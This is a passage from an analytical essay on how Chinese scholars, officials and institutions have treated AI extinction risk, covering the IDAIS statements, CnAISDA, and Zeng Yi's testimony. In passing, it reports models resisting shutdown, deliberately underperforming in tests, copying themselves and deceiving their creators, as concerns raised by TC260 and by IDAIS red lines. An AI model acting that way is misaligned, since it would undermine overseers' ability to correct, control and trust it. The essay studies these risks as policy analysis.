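Hinton told the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025 that AI might soon surpass humanity and threaten its survival. In response, Dong Ting, of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, asked in *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* (2025) why even survival can't unite humanity if the threat is truly existential. Dong answers that defining the risk has itself become a competition. In Dong's account, American talk of "existential risks" from "frontier models" presents American companies as both the source of the danger and indispensable partners in controlling it. Europe stresses ethics, where its regulators have experience. China calls AI safety a global public good, which challenges Western dominance.

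All this may be true without making the danger any smaller. Dong concedes this, writing that acknowledging construction "doesn't mean denying reality". The opening question is also weaker than it looks, because failure to cooperate is poor evidence that a threat is unreal or even disputed. Dong treats the danger of nuclear weapons as objective and the science of climate change as increasingly solid, yet states raced to build nuclear weapons and have been slow to deal with climate change.

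Dong's account does help in interpreting Chinese warnings. In an article after the Hugging Face incident, Zhong Yan criticised Europe for regulating so strictly that it hampers innovation and America for paying too little attention to safety. The article cited a real incident as proof of America's inattention, but it also used that incident to criticise America.

In an interview, Zhu Songchun, who heads Peking University's Institute for Artificial Intelligence, called the race for general-purpose AI a struggle to control the narrative. According to the summary that introduces CSET's *The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence*, he meant the narrative that other countries can't catch up with America's data, computing power and chips. He was complaining about lost confidence and investment, not discussing extinction, so the interview doesn't show that he is a critic of extinction warnings.

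### From a low priority to the Party's journal

In a November 2025 report, CAICT prioritized AI harms by their severity, their likelihood and the maturity of the technology. It rated loss of control over AGI "medium-low" because, although the harm would be very severe, it was unlikely in the near term and the technology was immature. It rated data leaks from chatbots in certain industries higher, as a medium priority. According to AI Safety in China, CAICT still recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation for loss of control.

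This is hard to reconcile with making extinction a global priority. The disagreement is partly about method. Multiplying severity by likelihood gives a very different order. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing eight billion people amounts to eight million expected deaths, far more than any chatbot leak would cause. But CAICT was advising on what to govern first, and for that purpose it is reasonable to put off a distant problem if there will still be enough time to prepare for it.

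Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, was less willing to wait and argued for a legal "safety valve" that would let the State Council, China's cabinet, temporarily halt the development or use of specific high-risk systems. He cited leading scientists' warnings that superintelligence could threaten human survival. The Statement's organisers had hoped for this kind of influence. Zhou admitted that Chinese lawyers disagreed about whether the country needed a comprehensive AI law.

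Chinese officials had expressed concern about control before either proposal. MIRI records that China's ambassador told the Security Council in July 2023 that AI must not become a "runaway wild horse" and that people must be able to press "the stop button". In a speech that carried far more weight, on 17 July 2026, Xi Jinping called for measures against loss of control, and for monitoring, early warning and emergency response so that AI is "always under human control". The passages MIRI quotes contain nothing about extinction, and losing control of an AI system would not necessarily kill anyone.

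In September 2026 TC260, China's main standards body for cybersecurity and AI, described a trend towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI, and asked whether the speed and direction of development might exceed human control. It also discussed industry reports of models that resisted being shut down or deliberately underperformed in tests.

Two months later, Qiushi itself published a warning about a threat to human survival. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to meet the real challenges of global AI governance"), Qing Yuan (2026) writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. Qing Yuan adds that in an intelligence explosion, AI might develop unexpected goals, and there might even be major *anquan* risks that threaten human survival (威胁人类生存). The reference to human survival removes the usual ambiguity of *anquan*. The claim that models already show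 these signs is also hard to reconcile with CAICT's judgement, a year earlier, that the technology was immature.

The passage is a single sentence in a long essay. It comes at the end of a list that starts with deepfakes, followed by attacks on water and power systems and autonomous weapons. The essay's recommendations, which Qiushi's website republished on 27 November, are milder than the warning. They call for red lines and human control, but also for room for industry to experiment. The essay recommends that international cooperation begin with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. These are easier to agree on, but cooperating on them would not stop a system from escaping control.

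### How far this represents Chinese opinion

Most of the people in this debate are journalists or professors of policy, law or international relations. Almost none are engineers who build large models. The Party journals show what the leadership is willing to print, but even they contain differing views. For example, Hongqi Wengao published Yang's description of AI as a "production tool" about five weeks before Xi's speech.

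Some academics who did not sign the statement take the danger seriously. In *Catastrophic Risks of Super-Intelligence and Pluralistic Countermeasures*, Yang Qingfeng (2025) proposes that a superintelligence ordered to shut down should obey because it treats humans as ends, and should not copy itself or talk people out of the order. This assumes that the superintelligence already has the right values, and giving it those values is most of the problem. Xie (2025), a management scholar at Zhejiang University of Technology, regards AI as a small technical domain within automation in *Artificial Intelligence will not Replace Humans but Could Destroy Them*, but still thinks it could be lethal.

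*PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism* (Fu, 2025) describes a growing number of AI sceptics in China's media, universities and policy circles. Their worries include hype, uncoordinated spending and the effects on workers, as well as safety. Someone who expects AI to disappoint has little reason to write about extinction, so silence on the subject doesn't show agreement or disagreement with the warnings.

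Surveys reveal little about how others in China judged extinction warnings. Zhang Jiaxin cites one by University College London in which only 3 per cent of about 4,000 AI researchers worried about existential risk, but gives neither the wording nor a figure for China. The wording matters because far fewer people will name extinction as their main worry than will agree that it deserves attention. The surveys of the Chinese public available by October 2023 were outdated, had few participants and often asked imprecise questions. One suggested that both the public and AI scholars in China saw existential risks in AGI but wanted it developed anyway, presumably because they thought the risks could be controlled. Zhang Ya-Qin holds much the same view.

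## What the signatories did afterwards

Signing the Statement took a few minutes and committed nobody to anything, so the signatories' later actions are a better guide to how seriously they meant it. Zhang Ya-Qin and Zeng Yi both went on to sign longer texts with specific demands, and Zeng also helped build two institutions.

### Five meetings on AI safety

In October 2023 Zhang, Andrew Yao, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell convened the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) at Ditchley Park, near Oxford. Four more meetings followed. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists the signatories of the first four texts. Zhang and Zeng are both on the Oxford and Beijing lists. The Venice list includes Zeng, who joined remotely, but omits Zhang, who attended in person. The omission is probably a mistake, because the *International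 Dialogues on AI Safety* page lists Zhang as a Venice signatory. Zeng is not on the Shanghai list.

The London participants drafted and signed their text together, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) ("Preventing AI-driven attacks from causing large-scale harm to society"). Zhang was one of them, but the institute doesn't mention Zeng.

| Meeting | Zhang Ya-Qin | Zeng Yi | Main danger |
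|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | Signed | Signed | Existential risk "in the coming decades" |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Signed | Signed | Catastrophic and existential risks |
| Venice, September 2024 | Probably signed | Signed | Catastrophe "for all of humanity" |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Signed | Not on the list | Systems that undermine human control |
| London, April 2026 | Presumably signed | Not mentioned | Cyberattacks and biological attacks |

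The Oxford signatories made demands that the Statement had left out. They asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety, and governments to fund academic and non-profit safety research in at least the same proportion. They also wanted governments to register powerful models and set red lines. If a system crossed one, its operators would have to shut it down immediately, along with every copy. The signatories did not explain how anyone would find every copy of an open-source model that thousands of people had already downloaded. CHAI, the Berkeley research centre that co-organised the meeting, published the full text in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023).

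In the English version, the signatories say they believe that "AI may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades". The Chinese version is stronger, with 将 ("will") where the English has "may". Zhang's institute, Tsinghua AIR, published the Chinese version on its website with his name and Zeng's among the signatories, so they were warning Chinese readers as well as foreign ones.

In Beijing the participants specified the red lines, which would prohibit AI systems that can copy or improve themselves without human involvement, seek power or deceive their creators, as well as systems that help people build weapons of mass destruction or conduct cyberattacks. The head of the Chinese AI company Zhipu and ByteDance's head of research signed the proposal. The scientists presented it to senior Chinese officials the next day, and the organisers reported that the officials were enthusiastic.

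The Venice text focuses more on enforcement. Before releasing a model above a certain level of capability, its developer would have to present a "safety case", a quantitative argument that would convince other scientists the design is safe. Countries could make access to their markets depend on compliance. The signatories no longer gave a figure for safety spending and instead asked for international funds that would grow to a "significant fraction" of global AI research spending. Zeng and Xue Lan took part remotely, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:AI安全是“全球公共产品”,全球合作刻不容缓* (2024) ("AI safety is a 'global public good', and global cooperation cannot wait").

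By the Shanghai meeting, the signatories thought some existing systems already showed the "capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' control. Wei Kai, who directs the AI institute at CAICT, was one of them. Four months later, CAICT rated loss of control over AGI only a medium-low priority despite Wei's signature, although he may have disagreed with the rating.

In London, the participants mainly discussed the spread of dangerous capabilities to criminals, terrorists and lone individuals. They expected people with very few resources to gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year, and biological misuse to follow soon after. They asked governments and developers to agree on legally binding thresholds that would trigger testing and delayed release, and they wanted compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA. They mentioned loss of control only briefly, as one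 of the risks ahead. The stakes they gave were catastrophic but far short of extinction, at "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" in the English text and hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives in the Chinese.

Zhang took part in all five meetings, which is strong evidence that his interest lasted. Taking part required little of him as a researcher, though, since most of the demands were on governments and leading developers. Around the time of the Venice meeting, his institute set up a joint centre with ByteDance for research on scalable large-model technology. The centre is consistent with the meetings' texts, which would restrict dangerous systems rather than large models in general, and with his view that safety should allow the technology to go ahead.

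Zhan Xianyuan, Zhang Jianyi and Cai Hengjin are not on the lists for the first four IDAIS meetings. Their absence is weak evidence about their opinions, because IDAIS aimed to bring together senior scientists and Zhan, for one, was an assistant professor when he signed the Statement.

### The call to prohibit superintelligence

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the pause letter, published a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence. The prohibition would last until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in", according to the institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*. The institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* page has since recorded more than 71,000 signatures.

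Zhang Ya-Qin and Yao signed the call, according to The Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures*. Zeng later said that he and Xue Lan had supported it too. The Future of Life Institute also named Peng Zhang, presumably the Zhipu chief who had signed the Beijing text, among the AI company executives who signed.

Signing this call was a much bigger commitment than signing the Statement. Someone who wants AI to develop as fast as possible can agree that extinction would be bad, but can't easily support a ban on the most powerful form of AI for an unknown period. Zhang's signature is still compatible with his optimism. Seven months earlier he had said that technical risks "can all be overcome", and someone who believes this will expect scientists to reach a consensus eventually. The call would also allow AGI as Zhang defines it, which would surpass most people but not necessarily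 all. It doesn't specify who would judge whether either condition had been met, so two people could sign it expecting bans of very different lengths.

### Zeng on Capitol Hill

On 30 April 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders convened a discussion of AI risk on Capitol Hill, which Zeng and Xue joined remotely from China. The other speakers were Max Tegmark and David Krueger, who had also signed the Statement. Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation* contains a transcript.

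Sanders asked whether Hinton was exaggerating when he gave AI a 10 to 20 per cent chance of wiping out humanity. Zeng replied, "Well, I should agree", apparently meaning that he agreed with Hinton's warning, but he gave no figure of his own. He explained that there was no scientific evidence of a practical way to keep superintelligence safe. His published remarks refer to "catastrophic" risk and don't use the word "extinction", which he had used at the UN in 2023.

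He then returned to short-term AI, his main concern in 2023. "We don't need a superintelligence to bring catastrophic risk right now," he said, because people misunderstand a system that only processes information. This time he put more of the blame on companies, for encouraging people to believe their products understand things or even have feelings. His view of today's AI had therefore barely changed in three years of rapid progress, but he now wanted a ban on superintelligence. In 2023 he had asked for a six-month pause, safety testing and an international committee.

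Zeng also explained why people would fail to notice a dangerous operation in time, which he hadn't done in 2023. He said people lose control when they hand decisions to an AI and can't tell when to intervene, partly because it works too fast for them to identify the danger. His explanation makes an undetected error more plausible, but not an error that kills everybody.

The second gap concerned why a superintelligence would learn its ethics from human behaviour. Zeng answered that AI is "a mirror" because it learns from human data. His Beijing institute had identified 94 classes of AI safety threat and found a counterpart for each in human society. But a resemblance doesn't prove that AI learned a behaviour from humans. A system trained by trial and error could discover by itself that deception works, and in that case humans becoming kinder wouldn't make it honest.

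Less convincingly, Zeng cited Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing to argue that a provably 100 per cent safe AI may be impossible. Their results show that no general method can settle every mathematical statement or predict, for every program, whether it will stop. They don't rule out proving a particular program safe, and the harder problem is probably defining "safe" precisely enough to prove it. If Zeng is right that people can only maximise safety, the scientific consensus he wants before anyone builds superintelligence can't be that it carries no risk.

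Zeng still wasn't opposed to powerful AI. He disagreed with Krueger's darker view of the future and hoped for a "super altruistic" AI that would live alongside humans and other animals. He also told Sanders that consensus was no longer enough and that the world needed concrete, technically feasible actions.

### Zeng's institute and the national network

By then Zeng was running the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) compares it to a national AI safety institute, but for a single city. Britain and the United States had created the first national institutes in November 2023 to test advanced models for dangerous abilities, and Zeng's institute appears to test Chinese models.

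Several Chinese groups wanted to become the national equivalent. Zeng announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June 2024, and three months later he showed the UN a slide about a national research network. The official body, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), launched in February 2025 at the AI summit in Paris. It is a coalition that includes Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT, so the government didn't have to choose among them. Its leading figures include Zeng, Yao, Xue and Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs.

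CnAISDA's founding document calls on scientists and governments to agree on when an AI system is dangerous enough to trigger an early warning, and it includes "existential risks to humans" among the dangers. CnAISDA has no evident power to make developers act on such a warning, and it doesn't test models itself, though its members do. When Singer and colleagues wrote in June 2025, it seemed to have no staff, research teams or budget of its own, whereas the British institute had more than 100 employees and £50 million a year.

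Zeng also kept up his 2023 interest in international bodies. He served on the UN's advisory body on AI and co-led a report for the World Internet Conference, a Chinese-hosted forum, that proposed a UN-centred global framework for AI safety, according to AI Safety in China. In November 2025 he co-chaired the launch of another research network on AI governance, as Beijing Normal University (2025) reported. This work suggests that he did not sign only for appearances, although most of these bodies can only advise.

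### A voice abroad

A sceptic could conclude that CnAISDA exists mainly to give China a voice abroad. In 2025 its website was only in English, and its English name puts safety before development, the reverse of the order in its Chinese name. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes it as more of an engagement platform than a supervision system. Singer and colleagues evidently wrote that article too, so it isn't independent support. But in their own paper, which is hardly promotional, they say they think the government backed CnAISDA largely because it wanted a part in global discussions.

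Chinese companies' safety commitments are mixed evidence. Seventeen companies, including DeepSeek, signed commitments in December 2024 through an industry alliance linked to CAICT, but DeepSeek was missing from the next round in July 2025. AI Frontiers reports that no Chinese company that had signed the similar international commitments from the 2024 Seoul summit had fulfilled them, though companies elsewhere also had a patchy record.

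The work of CnAISDA's members inside China is the best evidence against the sceptical reading. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a procedure for managing the risks of advanced AI, with test results for Chinese and foreign models. The laboratory used testing software from the British institute. In 2026 the laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, became chair of a domestic AI safety group whose vice-chairs include Wei Kai and a representative of a research institute under the Ministry of Public Security, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. China doesn't need such a group to impress foreigners. CnAISDA may therefore mostly speak for China abroad, even though some of its members do serious safety work at home.

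### Did the Statement influence policy?

Singer and colleagues, writing for Carnegie, claim that the Statement and the Bletchley summit helped legitimise AI safety in China. They base their account on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language documents. The order of events is consistent with their claim, as is Zeng's career. He signed the Statement, briefed the UN and then helped to build CnAISDA.

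The evidence is stronger for the half of the claim about Bletchley. The Chinese government endorsed the summit's declaration, which mentions "catastrophic" harm, and the new British and American institutes gave Chinese experts models to copy. At a Beijing conference in June 2024, several Chinese panellists responded enthusiastically when Tegmark raised the subject of a Chinese institute.

The Statement gave them no such model. Of the four people whom Singer and colleagues profile as builders of CnAISDA, only Zeng is among the signatories the Center for AI Safety displays. There is little reason to think the other three, Yao, Xue and Fu, needed the Statement to become involved. Zeng and Xue had also served on the committee that called in 2021 for AI to remain under human control, so the idea appeared in Chinese policy documents two years before the Statement.

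Other causes could explain much of the later change. China launched its own Global AI Governance Initiative shortly before Bletchley, and it had diplomatic reasons to join any forum writing rules for AI. The Communist Party's leadership called for an AI safety supervision system in July 2024, in a passage that also covered other public safety threats such as pandemics. Chinese models were also becoming much more capable, which made their risks a domestic problem. In April 2025, three months after DeepSeek's breakthrough, the Politburo asked for "technical monitoring, risk warning, and emergency response". Singer and colleagues see this as a possible sign of CnAISDA's influence, but officials could use the same words about floods or epidemics. All these causes had been at work by the time Xi gave his speech on loss of control in July 2026, three years after the Statement.

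The Statement probably helped the signatories build contacts more than it influenced Chinese policy. Tegmark visited Zhang's institute as a fellow signatory in June 2023 and signed the Oxford text with Zhang and Zeng four months later. Tegmark's institute also organised the superintelligence call. They might well have met without the Statement, but it gave them a shared position before any of these projects began.
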